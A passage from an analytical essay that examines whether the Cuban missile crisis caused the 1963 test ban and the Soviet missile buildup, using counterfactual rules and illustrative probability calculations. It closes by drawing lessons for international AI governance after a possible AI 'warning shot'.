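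The growth in the Soviet force up to 1965 came almost entirely from the R-16, known in the West as the SS-7. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* puts about 200 R-16s in service by early 1966. The crisis can't have started this part of the buildup. According to Missilery.info's *R-16 strategic missile system with 8K64 missile (R-16U/8K64U)*, the government ordered the missile's development in May 1959 and later told the designers to hurry so that mass production could start in 1962.

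Two newer missiles account for most of the later growth. The dates below come from the Federation of American Scientists' pages on them, *R-36 / SS-9 SCARP* and *UR-100 / SS-11 SEGO*.

| | R-36 (SS-9) | UR-100 (SS-11) |
|---|---|---|
| Government approved development | 16 April 1962 | 30 March 1963 |
| First flight test | 28 September 1963 | 19 April 1965 |
| First regiments on alert | 5 November 1966 | 24 November 1966 |
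| Scale of deployment | 268 launchers built, 1965–73 | 990 missiles, 1966–72 |

The government approved the R-36, a very large missile, six months before the crisis. The leadership had approved a competitor, the UR-200, in 1961, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *UR-200*. In September 1964 Khrushchev watched launches of both at the Baikonur test range, then canceled the UR-200, as RussianSpaceWeb recounts. He lost power the following month, and construction of the R-36 launchers began in 1965.

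The UR-100 missile is the best evidence that the crisis affected the buildup. The Soviet government approved it five months after Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and it made up 982 of the 1,254 newer missiles in Kataev's list for 1970. It was light and sat in a simple, unmanned silo, so the Soviet Union could deploy it in large numbers, as the United States was doing with Minuteman. Some of these missiles may not have threatened the United States, since the UR-100 also had a heavier warhead for closer targets in Europe and Asia.

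The idea for the missile may still predate the crisis. Military Review's *UR-100*, a popular history and a weaker source than the others, says that Khrushchev chose Vladimir Chelomey's proposal over Mikhail Yangel's. Both designers had proposals for him by March 1963, and they may have started work on them before October 1962. The Federation of American Scientists dates the start of engineering work to 1962 but doesn't give a month.

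Approving a design was also a much smaller step than deploying almost a thousand missiles. The UR-100 first flew six months after Khrushchev's fall, so Brezhnev's government probably made most of the decisions about how many to build.

### What Soviet officials remembered

As the Soviet Union was breaking up, researchers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials about the years 1965 to 1985. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarized the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Nearly all the officials said they had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. They wanted more ICBMs because they thought the Americans meant to stay ahead. They relied on land-based missiles because submarines were more expensive and, given Soviet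 geography, harder to deploy.

The officials also blamed the arms industry. They said it delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested, that rival design bureaus built several missiles for the same job, and that industry officials resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, concludes that internal pressures like these shaped the size of Soviet forces more than international events did. Hines also directed the BDM study, so his conclusion is not independent confirmation. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much influence.

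The evidence about industry also fits the 1970s better than the 1960s. In the BDM account, the missile builders gained much of their power from the early 1970s, as Brezhnev's health failed. By then the Soviet Union already had more ICBMs than the United States. The designers Yangel and Chelomey were competing for orders earlier, but Khrushchev could still choose between them and cancel the loser's missile.

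Podvig's evidence about the silos is another clue to what Soviet leaders wanted. Western analysts thought that a UR-100 silo could withstand a blast pressure of about 700 pounds per square inch. According to Soviet documents, the UR-100 and R-36 silos of the 1960s could withstand only about 30. Few of these missiles would have survived an American attack, so they were useful mainly for striking first.

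A government that wanted above all to be able to retaliate would have built fewer missiles and protected them better. The Soviet Union may well have built the force it did because it wanted to stop being outnumbered as quickly as possible. That motive is consistent with Kuznetsov's remark, but the buildup could also reflect the industry's preference for large orders. Soviet leaders chose stronger silos only after an argument in the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants remembered as a "small civil war".

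### Did the crisis cause the buildup?

The fact that the test ban and the missile buildup both came after the crisis does not show that the crisis caused either of them. The idea of a three-environment ban was already in the Western draft treaty of August 1962. Soviet leaders had also approved the R-16 in 1959 and the R-36 in April 1962, so the crisis did not give them the idea of a large missile force.

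The Soviets had other reasons to build up their missile force. At the end of 1962 the United States had nearly seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and was adding hundreds a year, so Soviet generals would have wanted more missiles even if Khrushchev had never sent any to Cuba.

The delay is less of a problem for this claim than for the claim about the treaty. The UR-100 took more than three and a half years to go from approval to its first regiments, so a decision made in the winter of 1962–63 would have shown up in the numbers after 1966. Kennedy and Khrushchev, however, could have signed a three-environment ban within weeks of the crisis, because a draft already existed. But a Soviet response to Minuteman would have taken just as long as a response to Cuba, so the timing does not favor either explanation.

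Like the hotline, the UR-100 addressed a problem that the crisis had exposed, in this case Soviet inferiority, and Khrushchev approved it only a few months later. We have no record of how large a missile force Soviet planners had in mind before October 1962, so nobody can say how much the crisis added. The Soviet Union would most likely have built a large force anyway, and the humiliation in Cuba probably helped the generals get it sooner or make it larger.

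Anyone who takes Kuznetsov's remark as proof that the crisis caused the buildup should also take Khrushchev's letters of October 1962 as proof that the crisis caused the treaty. The letters are better evidence, because Khrushchev wrote them during the crisis and had the power to act on them.

### Strength, fear or both

The simplest reading of the buildup is that Soviet leaders learned from the crisis that they needed to be stronger. American leaders drew a similar lesson. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes Kennedy telling Adenauer in November 1962 that the United States had got its way over Cuba "because it had superior conventional and nuclear forces", and that the West should strengthen both. If each government thought that military strength had decided the crisis, Schlesinger was wrong about its main lesson, and the treaty needs another explanation.

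Some Americans saw the buildup as a rejection of restraint. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, later complained that Washington had signaled to Moscow to match its forces "and stop there", according to the chapter *The Nitze Scenario*. He thought the Soviet Union could have been aiming at either parity or superiority. But the American force leveled off only in 1967, after growing fivefold in five years, so a Soviet planner in 1963 or 1964 had seen no sign of restraint to copy.

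On the other reading, fear of war can make a government both arm and seek agreements. It may want more missiles to deter attacks and threats, and a hotline to keep a war from starting by mistake. The BDM interviews support this for the Brezhnev years, when the leaders who were building the missiles were also frightened of using them. In 1968 a Soviet Defense Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. During a 1972 exercise, according to a general who was there, Brezhnev "trembled" when he was asked to push a button, and asked the defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. That same year Soviet leaders signed their first agreement with the United States to limit the number of missile launchers.

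This reading could fit almost anything. If fear explains both new missiles and new treaties, neither is much evidence of whether leaders were afraid. The reading is more useful if it also predicts which agreements a frightened government will refuse. A government that felt frightened and inferior would presumably accept measures against accidental war but reject limits that left it behind. Soviet leaders did accept the hotline in 1963, and they agreed to limit missile launchers only once they had at least as many ICBMs as the Americans. The test ban fits this prediction less well, since it did little to prevent accidents.

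Restraint can also mean provoking fewer crises, rather than building fewer missiles. Cameron argues that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. Khrushchev could have learned that lesson and still built more missiles. The buildup is strong evidence against the view that the crisis taught Soviet leaders to limit their weapons, but it is almost no evidence of whether they became more careful in confrontations.

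The buildup is also a poor guide to what Khrushchev had learned, because he was out of office before most of the new missiles existed. It is harder to explain why he approved the UR-100 only three and a half months before telling Harriman that he had enough missiles. He may have been misleading Harriman, he may have thought that a light missile would let him spend less on heavy ones, or he may not yet have decided how many to build. His government accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963, six days after it approved the UR-100, which suggests that he saw no conflict between arming and reaching agreements.

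### Why the treaty did not get in the way

The test ban treaty does not mention missiles. A test flight without a nuclear warhead is not a nuclear explosion, so the treaty did not limit such flights. The R-36 first flew on 28 September 1963, four days after the Senate approved the treaty.

The treaty did not prevent either country from arming its new missiles. Most of the R-36s in Kataev's list for 1970 carried 20-megaton warheads. Soviet designers had tested very large weapons before the ban and could still test smaller ones underground. According to Cameron, McNamara assured Adenauer that the United States and West Germany should both "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty.

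Even the UN resolution on weapons in orbit did not stop the Soviet Union from developing an orbital version of the R-36 missile, much like the "global rockets" Khrushchev had mentioned in October 1962. Soviet designers began flight tests in December 1965, two years after the General Assembly adopted the resolution, and Kataev's papers list 18 of the missiles in service through most of the 1970s. The Soviet Union could argue that it was complying with the resolution because the missiles stayed in their silos and their warheads would not complete a full orbit.

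## Would there have been a test ban without the crisis?

It is hard to say how large a missile force the Soviet Union would have built without the Cuban crisis, because its earlier plans are unknown. Whether there would have been a test ban is also a counterfactual question, but it is easier to judge because Kennedy and Khrushchev had both written down what they wanted from a treaty a few weeks before the crisis began.

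Historians can hardly avoid counterfactual reasoning. The political scientist Lebow (2009) points out that anyone who says x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have happened without x. But a writer can invent whatever alternative history suits the argument, and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed such reasoning as a parlor game.

### Rules for altering the past

Political scientists have tried to answer Carr's objection by setting rules for counterfactual arguments. Tetlock and Belkin (1996) drew up the first systematic set in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, which includes a chapter on the missile crisis. Levy (2015) revised and extended the rules in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

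A historian making a counterfactual argument should specify which event to change, what would have followed, and each step between the two. The change should be as small as possible. A failed assassination at Sarajevo in 1914 meets this standard because the plot nearly did fail, but a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does not, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed much else. Some historians also accept only alternatives that leaders are known to have considered at the time.

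Two further rules are important for 1962. The assumptions must be compatible with one another, so a historian who removes one event must also remove whatever depended on it. The historian must also consider that people in the altered history would have kept making plans, which might have led to much the same outcome.

Long stories are also less likely than they sound. If a story has four steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a 41 percent chance of coming true.

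The wording of the question affects the answer. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, describes an experiment in which he and Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful ending to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. These are logically the same question, but when the experts had to consider the violent endings, they thought events could more easily have gone differently. Someone who asks only why the test ban succeeded will probably make a similar mistake and underestimate how likely the talks were to fail.

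### What "no crisis" could mean

Levy notes that "no assassination at Sarajevo" could mean that the gunman missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody tried. Austria might have reacted differently in each case. "No missile crisis" is just as vague. Khrushchev might never have sent the missiles, the Americans might not have found them in time, or Kennedy might have found them and let them stay.

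History would have needed only a small change for Khrushchev never to have sent nuclear missiles. He was also sending Cuba troops, anti-aircraft missiles and other conventional arms, and he could have stopped there. In the conversation of 29 September 1962 transcribed by Naftali and colleagues, Bohlen told Kennedy that the Cubans had wanted to join the Warsaw Pact and that Moscow had refused and sent arms instead. Neither man knew about the nuclear missiles. Until mid-October, American officials believed Khrushchev had sent none, so what they wrote and planned in those weeks is unusually direct evidence of what they would have done if he hadn't.

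Khrushchev's reason for not sending the missiles would matter, though. Many American officials later believed that he would not have sent them if Kennedy had been tougher over Cuba and Berlin in 1961. Lebow thinks the Soviet evidence suggests the opposite. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to invade Cuba, and he sent the missiles secretly because he thought the American navy would stop them otherwise. If Kennedy had convincingly given up on invading Cuba, he might have prevented the deployment, but his whole relationship with Moscow would also have been different. It is simpler to suppose that Khrushchev decided conventional arms were enough.

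The Americans could also easily have missed the missiles for a few more weeks. *Diplomacy, military power combined to settle superpower dispute over missiles in Cuba* (Kelly, 2022), an interview with the historian Philip Zelikow, reports that John McCone doubted the Soviet explanations and persuaded Kennedy to order the flight that found the missiles. On 8 September a U-2 had disappeared over China. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) explains that this loss reopened the argument in Washington about how much risk to take with flights over Cuba. With a little more caution, Washington might not have photographed the launch sites until November.

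It is much harder to imagine Kennedy accepting the missiles. On 17 October, the day after Kennedy learned of them, McCone left a meeting with the impression that the president was leaning toward prompt military action.

### If Khrushchev had never sent the missiles

Without the crisis, Kennedy would still have written on 8 October that a three-environment treaty was "within striking distance". The negotiators would still have been due to meet on 12 November, seven weeks before their target date of 1 January 1963.

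To finish by January, however, they would have had to agree on the length of an underground test moratorium. Robert Kennedy had mentioned six months, and Khrushchev wanted five years.

The Senate made a compromise harder, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to consent to a treaty. The real treaty passed by 80 votes to 19, so it would have failed if 15 of its supporters had changed sides. That margin depended partly on the Joint Chiefs' support, and a moratorium would have ruled out the underground tests they demanded in return. Kennedy would also have been asking for consent without having forced any missiles out of Cuba, while Republicans were still accusing him of weakness over the Soviet arms there.

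A treaty by 1 January was therefore very unlikely, with or without a crisis. The end of 1963 is a better date for judging whether the crisis mattered, because Khrushchev would have had another year to drop the moratorium.

Most of his likely reasons for dropping it did not depend on Cuba. The quarrel with China would probably have become about as bad, though perhaps some months later. He would still have wanted to move money from weapons to fertilizer. The two countries would also have finished their big test series at about the time they actually did. The American series in the Pacific continued through the crisis, with explosions on 20, 26 and 30 October, and ended on 4 November. So by the new year both sides would have had less to lose from a ban on open-air tests.

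If Khrushchev had not made his inspection offer after the crisis, the two governments might have returned to the limited ban sooner. Or they might have kept hoping for a comprehensive ban, since they learned partly from the failure of that winter's inspection talks that they could not get one.

### Khrushchev's plans for Berlin

Without the missile crisis, the main threat to a test ban would have been Berlin. On 6 September 1962 Khrushchev told Stewart Udall, the visiting American interior secretary, that he would give Kennedy a choice: "go to war, or sign a peace treaty" that would end the Western garrisons' rights. He promised to do nothing until after the American elections on 6 November, and repeated the promise in his letter of 28 September and to the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, on 16 October. Time remarked that few diplomatic crises had ever been "so well advertised in advance".

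American officials took the threat seriously. On 10 September Kennedy and his advisers approved a sequence of military actions to take if fighting began over Berlin. On 28 September McNamara told reporters that the United States would use whatever weapons it needed to protect its vital interests, and that access to Berlin was one of them. American intelligence had also picked up signs that Eastern European security forces were preparing for a confrontation by November.

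Zelikow thinks the missiles were part of this plan. In his account, Khrushchev meant to reveal them in November and use them to win the argument over Berlin. He resented the American threat to start a nuclear war over the city, and missiles in Cuba would have shown that he could threaten the United States as well. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet leadership records, describe a similar plan. According to a HistoryNet interview about their book, Khrushchev intended to go to the United Nations that November with demands on Berlin, Laos and the test ban.

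There are reasons to doubt that he would have gone through with it. Gerhard Schröder, the West German foreign minister, told Kennedy on 17 October that Moscow might only be applying psychological pressure. He said that few other countries supported a separate peace treaty with East Germany, and that the Soviets could do little more in Berlin without causing a real confrontation. Naftali and Zelikow point out that West German officials had a motive for playing down the danger, because they did not want Washington to make concessions.

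According to the record posted by the University of Maryland, Khrushchev told Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, on 30 October that both sides had talked about Berlin to draw attention away from Cuba. But he had just had to withdraw his missiles, and he would not have wanted an ally to think he had lost a contest over Berlin as well.

Khrushchev's September letter was also milder than what he said to Udall. As quoted by the U.S. Department of State, he proposed to "continue the dialogue" in the second half of November, and Bohlen and Thompson expected him to come to the United States for it. Thompson thought he might accept an arrangement in which East German guards took over the checkpoints while the West kept holding Moscow responsible for access to Berlin. Kennedy asked why, in that case, Khrushchev had not signed his peace treaty in the past two years. Thompson answered that the Americans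 had never told Khrushchev they would accept East German guards.

Without the missiles, a Berlin showdown in November was probably less likely than Khrushchev's threats suggest. People sometimes argue that, had there been no missile crisis, he would have started a Berlin crisis that month and wrecked the test ban talks. But if Zelikow is right, Khrushchev was counting on the missiles to make a showdown possible. Under the rule about compatible assumptions, a historian who removes the missiles can't then assume that he would have forced one anyway from a much weaker position. And if Khrushchev was telling Novotný the truth, he had no serious plan for Berlin in the first place.

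It was still possible. Khrushchev had been promising a German peace treaty for four years, and Thompson thought he was personally "hooked" on the idea. But he had let earlier deadlines pass, so letting another pass would have been in character.

Cuba could have caused trouble even without nuclear missiles. In the same conversation, Kennedy said he was looking at a plan to build up a staging area in Florida in case the United States ever had to invade the island. Continued planning of this kind can bring an altered history back toward the real one. An American attack on Soviet troops in Cuba would probably have halted the test ban talks for some time.

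Nobody knows how a different crisis would have affected the chances of a test ban. The U-2 incident of 1960 helped wreck one set of talks, while an agreement followed the missile crisis within a year. If a Berlin crisis had frightened both leaders into signing a test ban, that would support the idea that crises lead to agreements, but it would also mean that the missile crisis was not necessary for the treaty.

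### If the missiles had stayed hidden

Suppose instead that the Americans had found nothing and Khrushchev had announced the missiles in November. According to an exchange among scholars published by ISSF, Kennedy had concluded that leaving them in Cuba would mean a more dangerous nuclear crisis over Berlin, beginning that month. He would then have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In its assessment after the crisis, the CIA took a similar view of the link between the missiles and Berlin.

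So this scenario still includes a crisis, only later and probably worse, and we can't learn much from it about what would have happened with none. The later crisis might not have ended peacefully. Lebow (2023) uses counterfactual analysis in *Facing Nuclear War* to argue that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than people generally assume.

If Kennedy had let the missiles stay, a treaty would have been less likely still. Khrushchev would have had little reason to drop the moratorium after such a success, and the Senate would have had even less reason to trust him.

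Zelikow credits the crisis with the test ban, saying that both leaders were "visibly sobered" by coming so close to disaster. That judgment is easier to accept if the alternative is that the missiles stayed hidden until November, because discovering them in October and removing them peacefully made a treaty much more likely than it would have been in that case. But Khrushchev had created the danger by sending the missiles, so the fairer comparison is with a history in which he never sent them.

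### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation makes it clearer what people are disagreeing about. All the probabilities in it are illustrative guesses.

Let p1 be the chance, as things stood at the end of October 1962, that the three governments would sign a three-environment ban by the end of 1963. Let p0 be the chance that they would have signed one by the same date if Khrushchev had never sent the missiles. If the crisis never hindered a treaty, the share of the outcome owed to it is:

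(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose p1, the chance of a treaty in time given the crisis, is 0.5. Although the treaty did happen, p1 should not be close to 1, since the talks were deadlocked in April 1963 and Western officials still had low expectations in June. In 100 histories that include the crisis, the governments would then sign a treaty in time in 50. If p0, the chance without the crisis, is 0.3, they would have signed in 30 of those 50 anyway, so the crisis accounts for the other 20, or 40 percent of the treaties. If p0 is 0.1, the crisis accounts for 40 of the 50, or 80 percent.

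Reasonable guesses about the same three steps can produce either value of p0. Each chance below assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Hopeful guess | Gloomy guess |
|---|---|---|
| No other confrontation wrecks the talks | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Khrushchev drops the moratorium in time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Kennedy signs, expecting the Senate to consent | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| p0, the product of the three | 0.30 | 0.10 |
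| Share owed to the crisis, if p1 is 0.5 | 40 percent | 80 percent |

Neither set of guesses looks absurd, but the crisis is a contributing cause under one and the main cause under the other. Multiplying the steps also leaves out some routes to a treaty, such as a Berlin crisis that frightened both leaders into signing, so p0 should probably be a little higher than the product.

The condition that the crisis never hindered a treaty may be false, given the winter lost to the inspection talks and the distrust that Khrushchev's deception caused. Suppose that in 5 of the 100 histories the crisis prevented a treaty that would otherwise have been signed. With p0 at 0.3, only 25 of the 50 treaties would then have happened anyway, so the crisis's share rises from 40 to 50 percent. The share rises because p1 is still 0.5, so the crisis must have produced more treaties in other histories to make up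 for the ones it prevented. When the condition fails, the formula gives only the lowest possible share.

The chance of a treaty without the crisis depends at least as much on the deadline as on these guesses. Suppose that chance was a steady 15 percent each year. The chance of going five years without a treaty is then 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44 percent, so the chance of a treaty by the end of October 1967 is 56 percent. Over the 14 months to the end of 1963, the same yearly rate gives only a 17 percent chance.

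To compare the two deadlines, suppose also that the crisis raised the chance of a treaty by the end of 1963 to 50 percent, and that the yearly chance then returned to 15 percent.

| Deadline | With the crisis | Without it | Share owed to the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1963 | 50 percent | 17 percent | 65 percent |
| End of October 1967 | 73 percent | 56 percent | 24 percent |

The crisis could have been the main reason a treaty was signed in 1963 even if one was probably coming in the 1960s anyway.

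Assuming the same chance of a treaty every year is a simplification, and it may overstate the chance in later years. China tested a bomb in October 1964, the same week Khrushchev lost power. His successors might have been less interested in embarrassing Beijing with a test ban, or more worried about falling behind in missile defense. If the opportunity was going to close in 1964, a treaty not signed in 1963 might not have come for a long time, so bringing it forward by a year would have been very important.

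### What should change the estimate

Evidence that the crisis frightened Khrushchev does little to change p0, the probability of a test ban without the crisis, because it is about how he felt when the crisis did happen. If the fear made him more willing to sign, the evidence raises p1, the probability of a ban with the crisis. The Western draft of August 1962 raises p0 somewhat, because the governments could sign quickly once they agreed. But Khrushchev had already rejected the draft, so it can't raise p0 much.

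The quarrel with China should move p0 more, because it was serious before the crisis and would have given Khrushchev a reason to sign anyway. His economic plans also raise p0, though by less. The threats over Berlin lower it, but only to the extent that he would have acted on them without missiles in Cuba. Taken together, this evidence puts p0 closer to 0.3 than to 0.1. The crisis then probably accounts for roughly half of the chance of a treaty by the end of 1963, and for much less over a longer period.

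New Soviet documents could change this estimate considerably. American ones would probably add less, because Kennedy's letters and recordings already show what he was willing to accept before he knew about the missiles.

Moscow's instructions for the talks of 12 November would be especially useful. If they allowed the Soviet delegates to accept a moratorium of a few months, or to sign without one, p0 should rise sharply, and even the January deadline would seem less unrealistic. If they required a five-year moratorium, p0 should fall. Records of what Khrushchev told his colleagues about Berlin that autumn would also help, especially if they showed whether, without missiles in Cuba, he would have tried to force the Western garrisons out.

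The most useful evidence would be a record of Khrushchev's decision to drop the moratorium, which he made some time before his speech of 2 July 1963. If he persuaded his colleagues by citing China or the cost of weapons, he could have made the same case in a year without a missile crisis. If he told them that Cuba had shown they could not wait any longer for a better treaty, p0 (the probability of a test ban without the crisis) should be much lower, and the crisis would deserve most of the credit for a treaty in 1963.

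## What the 1963 case implies for expecting an AI shock to bring an agreement

Several writers on AI policy expect governments to agree on serious limits only after something has gone badly wrong. They often call this a "warning shot", a disaster large enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. The missile crisis is an obvious precedent, since few people died and a treaty followed within a year.

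### The argument that agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that a crisis could lead to an AI agreement, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They think better summits will not change this, but a crisis might, because it would "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution".

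They don't think a crisis would be enough. Leaders would also have to see it as a shared danger, not an isolated failure. Someone would need accepted authority to act through existing institutions, and the main governments' incentives would have to stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last.

They test this on three shocks. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Every major economy was in trouble at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers they needed. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its cyber defenses, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. In the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly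 acted separately. Only the financial crisis quickly produced strong international rules. This record gives more support to the advice to prepare than to the hope that a crisis will bring agreement.

Chesterman (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. But Chesterman also praises the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a case of swift action. Scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer two years earlier, which was alarming but hardly comparable to a war. If a discovery like that counts as a crisis, the claim is much easier to defend but less useful for prediction.

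Other papers treat a shock as an opportunity that governments could easily waste. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) anticipates "narrow windows of opportunity" for cooperation, which the United States is most likely to use if it already has working domestic rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open how a warning shot could "translate into useful changes" and calls for historical case studies.

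### Why a shock might change nothing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a warning shot alone would not slow the race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. In Tan's model, the first of two rivals to deploy it wins the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage to each side if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the second mover gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

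First mover: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: −(1 − π)D

Each side prefers to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition becomes V > I/π. Suppose I is 10 and π is 0.8. Each side then prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But if D is 100, going first has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. When the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, each side deploys a system it expects to lose by, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

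A warning shot would make both sides raise their estimate of D, but D has no effect on this choice. It could even speed up the race if each side believed that its own system would be safer than its rival's, since greater danger would give each more reason to win. Tan thinks a shock would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make developers post a bond that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, or guarantee the loser a share of the prize.

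This result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the RAND Corporation, in which both sides can hold back if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. In that model, a shock that convinced both governments of the danger could bring restraint. The two models differ mainly on whether the race is already under way, with each side taking the other's acceleration for granted.

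The events of 1963 can't settle this disagreement, because both superpowers already had large arsenals and neither could win the Cold War by being first to test another bomb. But the Soviet missile buildup shows that a government can respond to a scare by racing harder.

A sudden advance by one side could itself be the shock. A LessWrong user called mikko imagines a Chinese laboratory making a breakthrough within days that threatens other countries with permanent defeat. Such a crisis would probably be harder to end than the one over Cuba, because confirming that AI development has stopped is harder than confirming that missiles have been removed.

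Some people want governments to act without waiting for a disaster. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged them to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a hard push for an international slowdown. The advantage of these proposals is that nobody has to be harmed first, but their supporters need to explain what would make governments accept limits they have so far avoided.

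### How much one case can support

People study the missile crisis as a model for AI partly because a treaty followed it. Choosing the case for that reason makes shocks look more likely to produce agreements than they are. The U-2 incident of 1960 helped wreck a test ban that was nearly ready, and the largest Soviet tests ever followed the Berlin crisis of 1961.

Nuclear accidents have had equally mixed results. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, through an existing international agency. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which has the same severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding plan.

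The 1963 treaty was also unusually easy to conclude, partly because Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled nearly all the world's nuclear tests between them. In AI, as Chesterman points out, private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments can still restrict these companies, as the United States has done by limiting exports of advanced chips, but officials depend on them for much of the technical knowledge needed to write and enforce a treaty.

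The other advantage was that instruments could detect the tests the treaty banned. Satellite photographs can show a large data center, but not what model its computers are training.

### What each reading of 1963 would recommend

If the crisis was decisive, governments should concentrate on what they would do after an AI shock. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency roles, deciding in advance what would trigger them, and preparing ways to shut models down. But the 1963 case is a reason to plan for much longer than the first few weeks, because the first round of talks after Cuba failed within about three months and the treaty took nearly six months more. If public alarm about an AI accident faded within a few months, governments might never make a second attempt.

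If the ready-made text mattered more, drafting should come first. Negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days partly because they could work from the Western draft of 1962. Wilkinson and colleagues want "off-the-shelf" treaty texts for a similar reason. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper calls itself illustrative and admits limited expertise in international law. A private draft like this can save diplomats time, but it can't show what governments would accept. The 1962 draft showed Moscow that, because two governments had written it and announced that they would sign it.

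On this reading, verification research would be the other priority, though in 1963 the two sides settled for banning tests they could already detect from home. China's objection to outsiders examining its model weights resembles Khrushchev's objection to inspectors. The most useful research might therefore identify which AI activities other countries can check without that access, so a first agreement could cover them. Tan warns that monitoring could reveal that a rival is about to deploy, and so push the side that is behind to rush out an unsafe system.

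If Khrushchev signed because of his quarrel with China and his economic plans, an AI shock might do little unless Washington and Beijing also had their own reasons to sign. For example, both might want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, whatever they thought of each other. The kind of shock would also matter. Wilkinson and colleagues think comprehensive rules are most likely after an economic or infrastructure crisis that hurts all the major powers equally. The missile crisis frightened both superpowers but humiliated only the Soviet Union, and the humiliation probably helped Soviet generals get more missiles. An AI crisis that made one country look weak could strengthen the people there who wanted to race.

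If the treaty passed because its parties gave up little, the first AI agreement will probably restrict things that governments don't much want to keep. Chesterman notes that limits on the use of AI in nuclear command and control seem to be gaining support. Presumably, few leaders want to hand the decision to launch over to AI. Governments are much less likely to give up training the most capable models, which both Washington and Beijing see as a source of national power.

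Such an agreement could also leave a gap, as the 1963 treaty did by allowing underground testing. A rule that covered only models released to the public would let companies use more dangerous ones internally, including to develop their successors. The public might overlook this gap if it pressed hardest to end the harm it could notice, as it did with fallout in 1963. Defense officials might also ask for more spending on AI in return for their support, just as the Joint Chiefs demanded a vigorous underground testing program.

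### How much a prepared text could add

For an agreement to happen, governments must want one, and they must finish it before they lose interest. Suppose that a shock raises the chance that they want one from 10 to 40 percent, and that a prepared text raises the chance that they finish in time from 30 to 80 percent. Suppose a shock itself has a 30 percent chance of happening. These numbers are illustrative guesses. Multiplying the chance of wanting an agreement by the chance of finishing it in time gives the first two rows below, and the last row is their average, weighted by the chance of a shock.

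| | Chance of agreement with a prepared text | Chance of agreement without one |
|---|---|---|
| A shock comes | 32 percent | 12 percent |
| No shock comes | 8 percent | 3 percent |
| Overall | 15 percent | 6 percent |

Preparation raises the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points if a shock comes and by 5 if it doesn't. Because a shock is less likely than not, more than a third of the expected benefit comes from cases where none occurs. So people who doubt that a shock will come still have a reason to draft an agreement.

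If Tan is right, a shock would not make governments more willing to agree, and the chance of an agreement with a prepared text would stay at 8 percent. If the shock intensified the race and halved their willingness, the chance would fall to 4 percent.

The text also matters less if governments stay interested for a long time, as they did in 1963. If governments without a text had a 60 percent chance of finishing in time, the chance of agreement after a shock would be 24 percent without a text and 32 percent with one.

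The calculation also assumes that drafting has no effect on what governments want. A draft with too many demands could put them off, while a modest one might persuade them that an agreement was possible. A good draft can also sit unused for a long time, as the Western draft of 1962 did.

### What happened in the autumn of 2026

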